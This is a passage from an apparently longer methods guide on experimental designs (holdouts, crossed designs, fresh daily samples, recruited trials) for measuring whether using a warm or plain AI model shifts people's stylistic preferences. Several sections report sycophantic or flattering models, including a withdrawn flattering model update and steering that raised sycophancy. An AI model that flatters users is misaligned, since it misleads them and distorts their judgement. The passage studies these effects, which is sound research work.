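2.8² × (0.57 × 0.43 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,700

The first product inside the brackets reflects chance variation in the exposed group and the second reflects it in the holdout. If the exposed group is very large, its average hardly varies by chance, so its term drops out:

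2.8² × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 4,850

The company therefore needs answers from about 4,850 people in the holdout, or about 5,100 if the exposed group has 100,000 respondents instead of an unlimited number. If 5% of the people it asks respond, it has to keep 97,000 users away from the model to get 4,850 answers. That response rate is realistic for an invitation inside an app. In an online appendix, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that of the Facebook users who saw their invitation, 4.7% in the ad-free group and 3.7% in the group with ads answered the main question.

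The required number of respondents is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. Detecting a one-point shift would take 19,400 respondents, four times as many as a two-point shift, while a ten-point shift would take about 200.

Asking each person to judge several pairs reduces the number of people, though by less than the number of pairs suggests. Someone who picks the warm reply once is likely to pick it again, so her second answer adds less information than a stranger's first. If *m* is the number of pairs each person judges and *r* is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the number of people needed is

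(number needed with one pair) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] ÷ *m*

In the earlier example, half of all users chose the warm reply 80% of the time and the other half chose it 30% of the time, which gives a correlation of about 0.25. With six pairs on warmth, the company would need 4,850 × 2.25 ÷ 6, or about 1,800 respondents, so it could hold back 36,000 users instead of 97,000. If it wrongly treated the six answers as coming from six different people, it would think 800 respondents were enough. At this correlation, the company needs at least about 1,200 respondents however many pairs each of them judges, because it still has to sample enough people of each kind.

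### Exposure that reaches the holdout

People kept away from one assistant can still use others. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) followed ten people for four days as they used several AI models in everyday life. Most were technically proficient and in their twenties, so the study can't show how common it is to use several models, but people like them could easily replace an assistant that a company withheld. Withholding it may also push people towards rivals, so the holdout group could end up using rivals more than the main group does.

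If 30% of the holdout group used an equally warm rival, as in the earlier example, the comparison would show only 70% of the effect. A two-point shift would appear as 1.4 points, and the company would need about 9,900 respondents to detect it instead of 4,850. The company should keep people who used a rival in the analysis, for the same reason that it should keep people who got access to the withheld model.

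Holdout members also read emails, reviews and articles that other people wrote with the assistant, and they talk to people who use it. Li's analysis assumes that one user's conversations don't affect another's, and she notes that this fails if users learn from each other. Twitter had a similar problem, because people with the old timeline still saw posts that others had found through the ranked one. Huszár and colleagues expected this to narrow the gap between the groups, so they thought their results were probably underestimates. Contact with people who use the assistant is likely to narrow a gap in taste too, but a holdout member who receives gushing AI-written emails every day could grow tired of warmth, which would widen the gap.

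A company that sells its assistant to employers could randomly assign whole workplaces instead of individuals, so that colleagues have the same model and mostly use it to write to each other. This would capture changes in taste that spread within a workplace. The company would need many workplaces, because answers from people in the same office tend to be similar, as several answers from one person do.

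A holdout can't reveal a shift in preferences that has affected everyone equally. Suppose 55% of people chose warm replies before AI assistants existed. Several years of AI-written text have since raised this to 63% even among people who don't use an assistant, and using one raises it to 65%. Comparing users with the holdout shows a gap of two points, although AI has shifted users' preferences by ten points. The comparison misses the other eight because AI-written text changed the holdout's preferences too, even though random assignment worked perfectly.

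Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the same limit on their own result. They compared Facebook with and without ads for an individual user while everyone else still saw ads. If nobody saw ads, the products on sale, their prices and the content on Facebook would also change, and their experiment can't measure those changes. A company can learn a little more by surveying a new holdout each year. If the share choosing warm replies keeps rising from one holdout to the next, something other than holdout members' own use of the assistant is changing their taste. The cause could be AI-written text or a fashion unrelated to AI.

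### When one group leaves more often than the other

A holdout is open to the survivorship bias described earlier, because people kept on a worse model have a reason to leave, and so do people who dislike the new one. Dropout can be lopsided even within a single session. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people dropped out of the group in which an AI system argued against their beliefs, compared with three in one control group and none in the other. In their main analysis, the researchers assumed that those who quit hadn't changed their minds, and they also calculated a range of effects without that assumption.

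Researchers commonly calculate such a range with trimming bounds, a method from the economist David Lee. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (Samii, Wang and Zhou, 2023) explains its logic. Suppose the company assigns 1,000 people to each group. After six months, 800 people in the exposed group answer the survey, and 520 of them (65%) choose the warm reply. Only 720 people in the holdout group answer, and 396 of them (55%) choose it.

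If everyone who would answer in the holdout would also answer in the exposed group, the 800 exposed respondents consist of about 720 who would have answered in either group and 80 who answered only because they had the new model. The holdout has no counterpart to those 80, so the company should remove them from the comparison. It can't tell who they are, so it calculates the result for the two most extreme choices of which 80 to remove.

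| Assumption about the 80 extra people | Remaining 720 choosing warm | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the warm reply | 440 (61.1%) | 6.1 points |
| All chose the plain reply | 520 (72.2%) | 17.2 points |

So the effect on people who would have answered whichever group they were in is between 6.1 and 17.2 points, before allowing for chance. This range is wide but excludes zero. If only 57% of the exposed respondents had chosen the warm reply, the range would have been −2.8 to 8.3 points, and the company couldn't have told whether the model had any effect.

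Bounds from real experiments can be equally inconclusive. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, the researchers had to trim 29% of the control group for one task, which turned an estimated effect of +0.77 into a range from −1.58 to +1.90. For another task they trimmed 24%, but the estimated effect was larger, at −4.96, and the whole range, from −7.01 to −3.34, was below zero.

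Unequal response rates can cause the same problem as departures. With the Facebook study's rates of 4.7% and 3.7%, the method would trim 21% of the ad-free group, because 3.7 is 79% of 4.7. If an assistant's holdout and exposed groups responded at those rates, and 55% and 57% of them chose the warm reply, the possible effect would range from −13 to +14 points. Meta's researchers had good reason to think their own groups were still comparable. The median time on Facebook was more than 11 years in both groups and differed by only 11 days. They also tested the effect of hypothetically adding enough long-standing users to the ad-free group to close that gap, giving all of them either the lowest or the highest valuations of Facebook. The difference between the groups remained insignificant.

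Trimming bounds depend on the assumption that the new model never makes anyone less likely to answer. That is doubtful for an assistant, because warmth can attract some people and put off others. Suppose each group of 1,000 contains 500 people who choose the warm reply 80% of the time and 500 who choose it 30% of the time. In the exposed group, 100 people who prefer plain replies leave. In the holdout, which has a plainer model, 100 people who prefer warm replies leave. Both groups now have 900 members, so there is nothing to trim. The exposed group chooses the warm reply 57.8% of the time and the holdout 52.2%, a gap of 5.6 points, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

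A safer calculation fills in all the missing answers, first with one value and then with the other. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) describes this method for yes-or-no outcomes. If the company applies it separately to each group, with one judgement per person, the exposed group's share could be anywhere from 52% to 62% and the holdout group's from 47% to 57%. The effect could then be between −5 and +15 percentage points, a range that correctly includes zero.

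Better records can narrow the range. Samii and colleagues use information about people from before the experiment to calculate bounds among similar people, then combine the results. For an assistant, the most useful information would be each person's first-day judgements. If these showed that the people who left the exposed group had preferred plain replies from the start, the company would know that its 5.6-point gap came at least partly from departures. Paying a random sample of former users to answer the survey would help even more, because their answers would replace some of the assumptions.

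### The cost of holding people back

A Facebook user who sees no ads probably doesn't feel deprived. Someone who has to use an older assistant may get worse help with her work or, if the new model is safer, worse advice in a crisis. The Facebook study did not go through an institutional review board, the committee that checks research on people at American universities and hospitals. The case for independent review is stronger when a company withholds something people rely on.

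A newer model isn't always better for users, however. People in a holdout from the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have avoided the flattering version that OpenAI soon withdrew. Random assignment is easiest to defend while nobody knows which group is better off, and the company loses that justification once it has good evidence either way. It should write down in advance what evidence would make it end the holdout early, and have someone outside the product team check for it.

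Withholding only one trait from the holdout group, the new model's warm manner, avoids much of the problem, because both groups can still have the model's new abilities and safety training. It is also the most direct way to answer the question about taste. If the company needs to keep the holdout group on the old model, it can still apply urgent safety fixes to both groups, as long as it records them as changes in exposure.

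An old model also costs money to run and maintain. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that the company retires older models so that it can focus on the most helpful ones. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT. A company that wants to keep people on an old model for six months has to plan for that before it sets the retirement date.

Telling people exactly what they are missing could spoil the comparison. *Threats & Analysis*, a lecture from J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, includes "evaluation-driven effects" among the main threats to a trial. For example, a user who knows she has last year's model may rate everything more harshly. The company can instead tell everyone at sign-up that people receive different versions for limited periods, and offer a way to opt out of such tests. Users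 who opt out before assignment never enter the experiment, but those who opt out later are still analysed as part of their original group.

People who pay for the newest model shouldn't be put in an old-model holdout without their agreement, though excluding them means the results won't apply to them. The company should make the holdout no larger than necessary. In the earlier calculation, asking each person to judge six pairs instead of one would spare about 60,000 people. When the agreed period ends, everyone in the holdout should receive the current model, which also lets the company see whether the groups' tastes still differ once both use it.

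## Giving people with different histories the same model

While a holdout is running, the company will probably also look at how each group rates its everyday replies. Suppose that after three months, people using a warm model rate its replies 70 out of 100 on average, and people using a plain model rate theirs 62. Part of that 8-point gap is the direct effect of the model in use, and the rest could be a history effect that built up over that time. An ordinary A/B test, which randomly gives some users version A of a product and others version B, measures only the total gap.

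If the gap widens from 4 points in the first week to 8 in the twelfth, tastes may have changed, but the company may also have improved the warm model, or people may have begun asking about things that suit warmth better. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe the same difficulty at Google, where they studied how people's reactions to search ads change over months. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for shifts in the direct effect by calculation. History effects were often much smaller than direct effects, so a slight seasonal change in a direct effect could hide them. Many things could cause such a change, and the researchers had no good way to predict which ones would. They also doubted that a correction resting on so many assumptions would be credible enough for important business decisions. So they showed people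 with different histories the same version at the same time.

### Google's two designs

People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads, and people who see good ones become more willing to click. The Google researchers call these changes ads blindness and ads sightedness. To measure them, they added a post-period to the A/B test, which then has three steps:

1. Randomly divide people into two groups and leave both on the existing version for a while. The groups should behave alike, and if they don't, something has gone wrong with the assignment.
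2. Give one group the new version for several months, and leave the other on the existing one.
3. Put both groups on the same version and compare them straight away.

In step 3 the direct effect is zero, so any gap beyond chance comes from what people saw in step 2. The company could do the same with the assistant by moving everyone to the plain model in week 13. If people who have used the plain model all along still rate it 62, and people switched from the warm model rate it 60, then three months of using the warm model have lowered ratings of the plain model by two points.

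The company has to wait three months for that answer. Google's researchers added a daily comparison to follow the change as it happens. A large pool of users stays on the existing version. Each day, the company gives the new version to a freshly drawn, small random sample of the pool for that day only, and compares this group with people who have had the new version throughout. Both groups see the new version on the same day, so a public holiday or a change elsewhere in the product affects them equally.

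| Group | Usual model | Model today | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-exposed users | Warm | Warm | 70 |
| Fresh sample | Plain | Warm | 66 |
| Plain group | Plain | Plain | 62 |

The long-exposed users and the fresh sample are rating the same model, so the difference between them is the history effect. The fresh sample and the plain group have the same history but different models today, so the difference between them is the direct effect:

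70 − 62 = (70 − 66) + (66 − 62)

Half of the 8-point gap is therefore history and half is the warm model itself.

The daily sample has to be small, or people in the pool will gradually gain experience with the new version. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, used a pool of about 50 million members and gave each a 0.42% chance of seeing a different density of ads. If LinkedIn drew the sample once a day, the average member would have spent less than half a day in three months with the altered feed. LinkedIn also showed each altered density to about a million other members all the time, but only on the mobile app. They still saw the normal number of ads on the website, which probably weakened the effect. If people use an assistant on both phone and computer, the test would need to change it on both.

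The daily sample is harder to run with an assistant than with ads. Few people notice an extra ad, but Nora would notice if her plain assistant became effusive overnight, and her rating of 66 might partly reflect surprise. The company could give each fresh sample the warm model for a week and ignore ratings from the first few days. This would reduce the effect of surprise but expose people to the warm model for a little longer.

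The other difficulty is that ratings are much rarer than clicks. A pool as large as LinkedIn's would supply 210,000 people a day. If each read ten replies and rated them as rarely as users left hearts in Meta's chatbot trial, they would produce only about 2,100 ratings, and those would come from people who felt strongly enough to react. Asking a random sample of each group for ratings would give a more representative result.

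### What the ad experiments found

Google's researchers used the daily sample to follow people's willingness to click under ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, willingness rose or fell quickly at first, then more slowly as it approached a new level. A curve of this shape follows

H(t) = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

where H(t) is the history effect after time *t*, L is its final size and *k* is the speed of learning. The researchers found that curves with the same *k* fitted all ten changes reasonably well.

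If an assistant's history effect grows toward 4 points, closing half the remaining gap every four weeks, the company will see 2 points at four weeks, 3 at eight and 3.5 at twelve. A company that already knew *k* from earlier tests could double the four-week result to estimate the final effect, without waiting months to measure it.

LinkedIn's results suggest that a single speed of adjustment may not fit everyone. Yan and colleagues found that daily users quickly settled into a new pattern of clicking, while people who hadn't visited for a month took much longer. Most of the long-term effects were still developing after three months. A company that surveyed users of an assistant after four weeks might catch most of the change among its heaviest users but only the beginning of it among the rest. It should fit separate curves to heavy and light users, even though each will be less precise.

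The size of the history effect also differed between the two companies. Google found long-term effects on smartphones strong enough that it cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. LinkedIn found that long-term effects on clicks and revenue were much smaller than the immediate ones. Showing more ads also immediately reduced people's other activity in the feed, but total activity didn't fall further over time. The number of active people changed gradually, probably because of less frequent users. So a company has no standard ratio for dividing its 8-point gap and has to measure both parts.

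Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that what Google users had learned depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked, measured by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it linked to. This helps to answer the worry that the apparent learning might come from a flaw in how Google tracked browsers over several months, because there is no obvious reason why the effects of such a flaw would vary with ad quality.

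People may come to like an assistant's style when its advice is good and stop liking it when the advice is bad, but the ad experiments only weakly support this. The Google researchers' model of ad quality covered changes to which ads people saw, and they found changes to the page's design much harder to understand. A warmer tone is as similar to a new page design as it is to a better ad. The researchers also had few results to learn from, since each one took about three months to produce.

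### Estimating the history effect from an ordinary A/B test

Drawing a fresh sample every day means rebuilding part of the system that assigns people to versions. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a method that Microsoft uses on ordinary A/B tests. It is a difference-in-differences calculation, like the earlier comparison of two groups that switched to a warmer model at different times:

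history effect by week *t* = (Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁)

T is the average for the group with the new version, C is the average for the other group, and the subscript is the week. Suppose the warm model's rating rises from 64 in week 1 to 70 in week 12, while the plain model's rises from 60 to 62. The warm group gains 6 points and the plain group gains 2, so the estimated history effect is 4 points.

This calculation works only if the direct effect stays the same throughout. If week 12 fell just before Christmas, for example, more people might ask about family quarrels, and warm replies would suit those questions better. The direct effect might grow from 4 points to 6, which would raise the warm model's rating to 72 and make the calculation give a history effect of 6. A fresh sample would have rated the warm model 68 that week, and subtracting 68 from 72 would have given the correct history effect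 of 4.

Sadeghi and colleagues accept that their method can't separate learning from other reasons for the effect to change over time. They consider large seasonal distortions rare and suggest running a doubtful test for longer or repeating it at another time of year. With assistants, model updates may be a bigger problem than seasonal changes. If the company keeps improving the warm model but leaves the plain one unchanged, the direct effect will grow every month, and that growth will be mistaken for a change in users' tastes.

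The method also assumes that no learning happens during week 1. If Nora gets used to warmth in three days, most of the change is already in T₁, so subtracting T₁ removes most of the effect the company wanted to measure. A shorter first period helps, as long as it contains enough ratings.

Missing data is harder to handle here than in Microsoft's tests. Researchers can often count someone who doesn't visit a web page as having made zero clicks, but they can't count someone who abandons an assistant as having rated it zero. They can instead use only the people who gave a rating in each period, but then they have to assume that the people left out are similar in both groups, which is doubtful for the reasons given in the chapter on holdouts.

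One of the Microsoft tests shows why it is worth checking whether an effect changes over time. On the MSN homepage, the company replaced a button that led to Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. But the increase in button clicks shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers think people had been clicking it in confusion because it no longer did what they expected. The calculation detected the decline in total clicks, and Microsoft stopped the test early. A new assistant could produce a similar spike in messages if people had to rephrase requests it had misunderstood.

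The calculation can be much more precise than a comparison with fresh groups, because each person's later behaviour is set against her own earlier behaviour. Sadeghi and colleagues compared it with a version of Google's design that divides *n* people equally into *k* groups and moves one group after another to the new version. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

- 2*k*σ²/*n* with fresh groups
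- 8(1 − ρ)σ²/*n* with difference-in-differences

where σ² is the variance of one person's score and ρ is the correlation between her scores in two periods. With 14 groups and a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error is about 2.6 times as wide with fresh groups. Much of that penalty comes from cutting the participants into 14 pieces. A company that can draw a new sample each day from millions of users wouldn't have to pay it.

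The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations of a 14-day test with a made-up effect that started at 1 and faded at a rate of 0.33 a day. Both methods estimated the starting size well. Difference-in-differences estimated the rate at 0.34 on average, while fresh groups gave 0.58 with a standard error of 2.1, which is close to useless. Predicting the final size of a history effect from a short test requires knowing the rate at which it fades. For an assistant, difference-in-differences is an easy way to search past A/B tests for signs of a history effect. A fresh sample is worth the extra work when the result will decide how the company trains its next model.

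### When the assistant has stored notes

The daily sample works because both groups receive the same treatment on the same day. They no longer do if the product adapts to each user. Two people using the same version of a video service can see entirely different films because one has watched for three months on that version and the other for three months on the old one. The difference between them then combines what they have learned with how the system has adapted to them.

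An assistant with memory has the same problem. After three months on the warm model, the assistant may have noted that Nora welcomes sympathy about her family but not about her spreadsheets. The notes on someone in the fresh sample come from conversations with the plain model and don't record when that person likes sympathy. Nora's rating of 70 could be higher than the fresh sample's 66 because the warm model now serves her better, even if her taste hasn't changed.

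A company can separate the two by varying the personalisation as well as the model. It could save a copy of everyone's notes on the day the trial begins. On the day of the comparison, the assistant would use the old copy for a random half of the long-exposed users and a random half of the fresh sample.

| Average rating of the warm model | Current notes | Notes from the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Long-exposed users | 70 | 67 |
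| Fresh sample | 66 | 66 |

When everyone gets the old notes, the history effect falls from 4 points to 1. The other 3 points came from notes the assistant collected while the long-exposed users were on the warm model. The test uses the old copy for only a day because an assistant that learned nothing for three months would itself change users' experience.

Old notes have a drawback too. Nora may be annoyed that the assistant has forgotten her new job, and long-exposed users will lose more than others if they have told it more. The company could reduce this problem by restoring only the notes about style and keeping the facts up to date, if it can tell the two apart.

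Stored notes can also hide a history effect in a post-period. Suppose both groups move to the plain model, but the stored notes on Nora record her liking for encouragement. The plain model may then answer her warmly. She never judges the plain replies that would have revealed a change in her taste, and the company finds no difference between the groups.

Restoring old notes doesn't remove the advantage of long-term users who have learned to write better requests, so both groups still have to judge replies to the same prompts.

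### The crossed design

The crossed design combines random exposure with the probe set. The company randomly assigns people to model A or model B for, say, twelve weeks. Everyone then judges a probe set in which each prompt has one reply from each model, written without using anyone's notes. If past exposure has shaped people's tastes, each group should lean towards the model it has been using, compared with the other group.

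To see why both groups should judge both models, suppose they gave these scores to identical replies.

| Model used for twelve weeks | Warm replies | Plain replies | Lead for warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Plain | 66 | 62 | 4 |

An ordinary A/B test, in which each group scores only its own model, would produce the 70 and the 62. The fresh sample adds the 66, but none of these scores shows how people used to warmth would judge a plain reply. If they scored it 66, warmth would lead by 4 points in both groups, and the only difference would be that they score more generously. In the table they score it 60, so warmth leads by 10 points in their group, 6 more than in the other.

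The fourth score also complicates the tidy split into 4 points of direct effect and 4 of history. That split measures the direct effect among people used to the plain model. Among people used to the warm one, the direct effect is 10 points, and the same total becomes

70 − 62 = (70 − 60) + (60 − 62) = 10 − 2

Both sums are correct. When past use has changed how people react to warmth, the size of the direct effect depends on whose reaction the company measures. An investigator who reports that "half of the gap is history" therefore needs to say which history they held fixed.

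Asking people to choose between two replies avoids most of the problem that some people score generously and others strictly. Suppose 62% of people who have used the warm model choose its replies, as do 55% of people who have used the plain model. The effect of history is then seven percentage points. This effect would be easy to miss, because most users of the plain model also prefer the warm replies, so they don't seem to favor the model they have used.

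The company can check whether people lean toward the model they used before by averaging the share of each group that chose its own past model. Here the shares are 62% and 45%, which average 53.5%. If past use had no effect, the same share of both groups would choose the warm reply, and the average would be 50% whatever that share was.

By the earlier formula, detecting a seven-point difference takes about 770 respondents in each group if each person judges one pair, or about 290 if each judges six.

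Replies from the two models will differ in more than warmth. If model A is also more accurate, its users may have learned to value accuracy. A company that only wants to know whether its ratings favour its own earlier models can accept this, because it is interested in each model as a whole. To find out which trait people have come to like, it should add some matched pairs of replies that differ in only one trait.

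Even if people lean towards the model they used, that doesn't show which group's preferences changed. The warm model may have increased people's liking for warmth, or the plain model may have reduced it. If everyone judged a few pairs of replies on the first day and both groups chose the warm reply 57% of the time, the warm group has since gained five points and the plain group has lost two. Random assignment lets us attribute only the seven-point difference between the groups to the models, because something else in those twelve weeks, such as a news story about flattering chatbots, could have pushed both groups down by two points. A third group that used neither model would show how much preferences had changed without them.

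### When the effect outlasts the model

A company might try a cheaper test on its existing users by taking the warm model away from a random half of them. As with the withdrawal of GPT-4o, if those users' liking for warmth doesn't fall afterwards, it could still have come from the model.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment on the social network X, which let people choose between a feed selected by its algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people answered questions about politics. About 76% of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest had been using the chronological one, so the study could measure the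 effects of turning the algorithm on and off.

| Effect on the share holding each view | Chronological to algorithmic | Algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |

Both effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and neither effect of switching it off was. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The estimated effect of switching it off was +0.02, which was precise enough to rule out a full reversal of about −0.12.

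Gauthier and colleagues favour an explanation based partly on whom people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following them. They kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so the posts still appeared in their feeds. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm raised the number of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds by 60%.

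The researchers point out that this could explain an earlier result on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. The algorithm could still have influenced people years earlier.

The study on X doesn't prove that the effect persists, because no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off. The two columns of the table describe different people, who had chosen different feeds before the study began. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have been to college. The contrast remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that unrecorded traits might explain it. For example, people who dislike having things chosen for them may avoid the algorithm and react more strongly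 when they have to use it.

An assistant's notes and custom instructions could have the same effect as the followed accounts. Someone who spent months with a warm model may have told it to be encouraging, and her next model will follow that instruction, so her exposure to warmth continues after the switch. If she still likes warmth, the company can't tell whether she would have without the instruction. To find out, it could reset the style settings of a random half of the people it moves to the plain model, with their permission.

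A company can test persistence properly by extending the crossed design. Everyone spends four weeks on a randomly assigned model, then a random half of each group switches to the other model for four more weeks. Suppose that after the first four weeks, 60% of people on the warm model chose the warm reply, compared with 55% on the plain one. All four groups judge the probe set after week eight.

| First four weeks | Next four weeks | Chose the warm reply |
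|---|---|---|
| Warm | Warm | 62% |
| Warm | Plain | 58% |
| Plain | Warm | 60% |
| Plain | Plain | 55% |

People who had the warm model first and the plain model afterwards still favor warmth by three points more than people who had only the plain one. So three of the five points that the first month added remained after a month without the warm model. A company that began with warm-model users and switched half of them to the plain model would have seen only the top two rows. It would have found a difference of four points, although eight weeks with the warm model made a difference of seven.

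## Testing exposure in a trial with recruited participants

The extended crossed design, in which people switch from one model to another over eight weeks, is hard to run on a company's own users because they came for help with their work and can leave whenever they like. An investigator can instead recruit people through a survey platform and pay them to talk to a randomly assigned model.

### When to recruit

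Researchers outside the AI companies usually have to recruit participants, because they can't withhold a model from its users or see who has used which model. A company may also prefer recruits for testing a style before release, or for testing a version so cold or so gushing that customers would complain. Recruits know from the start that they are in a study, and the investigator can ask them which other assistants they use.

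The cost is manageable. For *Tailored to you*, the study of personalised chatbots, researchers at Google DeepMind paid people $20 an hour. Five sessions averaging 26 minutes, an opening survey of about the same length and a $4 bonus come to roughly $56 a person, or about $55,000 for the 992 people they analysed. By the earlier formula, two groups of 500 people who judge six pairs each would be enough to reliably detect a shift in taste of about five points. Detecting a shift of two points would still require a company's much larger pool of users.

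Recruits don't use the model very much, which is the main weakness of these trials. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest so far. Its participants had 20 conversations of five to ten minutes each, or between one hour 40 minutes and three hours 20 minutes in total. Nora might spend that long with her assistant in a week. Many recruits also use assistants at home, which dilutes whatever the trial adds. Even if a trial like this found no change in taste, six months of heavy use could still have an effect.

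### From the first judgement to the follow-up

As in a holdout, everyone should judge the probe set before meeting the assigned model. Besides showing whether the groups started out alike, these baseline judgements reduce the number of people the trial needs. In the crossed design, detecting a seven-point difference took about 290 people in each group, with six pairs each. If the investigator adjusts for baseline answers, the number becomes

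290 × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between a person's share of warm choices at the start and at the end. In the earlier example, where half of all users chose the warm reply 80% of the time and the rest 30%, ρ would be about 0.67 if tastes stayed much the same, so about 160 people would be enough. The investigator should also remove inattentive people at this stage, before assigning anyone to a group.

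Researchers should then randomly assign both the model each person uses and how much they use it. Suppose 57% of all participants chose the warm reply at the start, and these are the results four weeks later.

| Assigned model | 4 conversations | 20 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 58% | 62% |
| Plain | 56% | 55% |

The gap between the models is two points among light users and seven among heavy users. Participants didn't choose how much to use the model, so the pattern can't come from people using a style more because they already liked it. The light users should spread their four conversations over the whole month and have the last one on the same day as the heavy users. Otherwise the two groups would differ in how recently they had used the model as well as in how much. As in the crossed design, another group should use neither model but answer the same surveys.

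Having participants judge a few pairs of replies each week would show whether their taste changes quickly or slowly. But people who compare warm and plain replies every week may start paying attention to warmth because of the questions. To check, the investigator can ask a random half of each group for judgements only at the start and the end, and see whether the two halves have the same preferences at the end.

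At the end, everyone judges replies from both models, as in the crossed design. A month later they judge replies again and report which assistants they have used since. If the seven-point gap has shrunk to two, most of the change in taste depended on continued exposure.

Four recent trials carried out parts of this plan: Kirk and colleagues' trial, the trial in *Tailored to you*, the month-long study with OpenAI described earlier (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*), and a trial of flattering chatbots by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*).

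| Trial | Use of AI | Groups | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 20 conversations in four weeks | Five degrees of friendliness | The model they had used, and whether they would seek AI companionship |
| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* | Daily for 28 days | Personal, open-ended or non-personal topics | Whether to take personal matters to AI or to people |
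| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI | The model they had used, and whether to ask it or friends and family for advice |
| *Tailored to you* | Five conversations in five days | Two kinds of personalisation, or none | The model they had used, and comfort asking AI or people for advice |

None of the four studies had people with different assigned histories choose between the same replies, so none measured how history affects preferences. They do show how people's reactions to one model change with use, and whether using AI makes people more inclined to turn to it.

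### How reactions to one model change

Habituation is the fading of an initial reaction, whether liking or dislike, with repeated exposure. The best evidence that users habituate to AI assistants comes from a trial by Kirk, who also led PRISM-X, and her colleagues. They recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, and varied how "relationship-seeking" the model was. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had its own experiences and takes a personal interest in the user.

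To control this, the researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations as it wrote. Adding the vector at full strength (+1) made the model very friendly, subtracting it (−1) made the model cold and formal, and there were three settings in between. In a test where simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models given written instructions instead shifted by about four points. Participants would therefore have found it hard to change their assigned style by asking, although the test used stronger settings than the trial did.

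After each conversation, people scored their model from 0 to 100. On how engaging they were, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only four points higher by the twentieth. Scores for the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while scores for the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. Over 19 sessions, these trends account for nearly all of the seven-point drop in the lead, and slightly more than half of the drop came from people finding the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging.

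Scores for helpfulness didn't follow this pattern. The two kinds of model scored about the same on average, 0.22 points apart, and this gap stayed stable over the month. People seem to have got used to the model's manner without changing their minds about how useful it was.

Most comparisons of AI styles measure only first reactions, as this trial did at the start. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's replies 9% higher in quality than a less agreeable model's, but that difference may not last. Kirk and colleagues note that companies often collect the preferences they use for training after a single interaction, when a friendly model is most appealing. A company that relied on newcomers' ratings, to avoid tastes its own model had created, might therefore build a friendlier assistant than people would enjoy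 after a month.

These averages go against Nora's story, in which a user finds warmth gushing at first and then comes to like it. But they don't show that a month of warmth reduces people's taste for it, because participants scored only the model they had been using. Suppose Nora's score for a warm reply drops from 70 to 67 over the month, and her score for a plain one, which the trial didn't collect, would have dropped from 60 to 52. She would like warm replies less than she did at the start, but she would prefer them to plain ones by 15 points instead of ten.

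Participants may instead have tired of flattery, because steering also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The subject of conversation also lost its novelty. The researchers had randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional matters and half to debate British policy. Emotional conversations began 2.6 points ahead on engagement, but this lead wore off.

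Four weeks is too short to show where the decline ends. If it continued at the same pace, the four-point lead would disappear after about 11 more sessions, but the learning curves in Google's ad experiments levelled off, and this one may too. The most intense setting was less popular than the moderate +0.5 setting, so a trial that compared only the two extremes would have left out the version people liked best. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28.

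Habituation isn't inevitable over a few weeks of use. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people consistently found the sycophantic model more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it, but those ratings stayed flat or declined slightly over 12 sessions. In *Tailored to you*, the rises in closeness, competence and usefulness mentioned earlier were 0.14 or 0.15 points a session, with or without personalisation. Personalisation had some effects, such as making people less inclined to follow the model's advice after the first session, but repetition had more influence on how people saw the chatbot.

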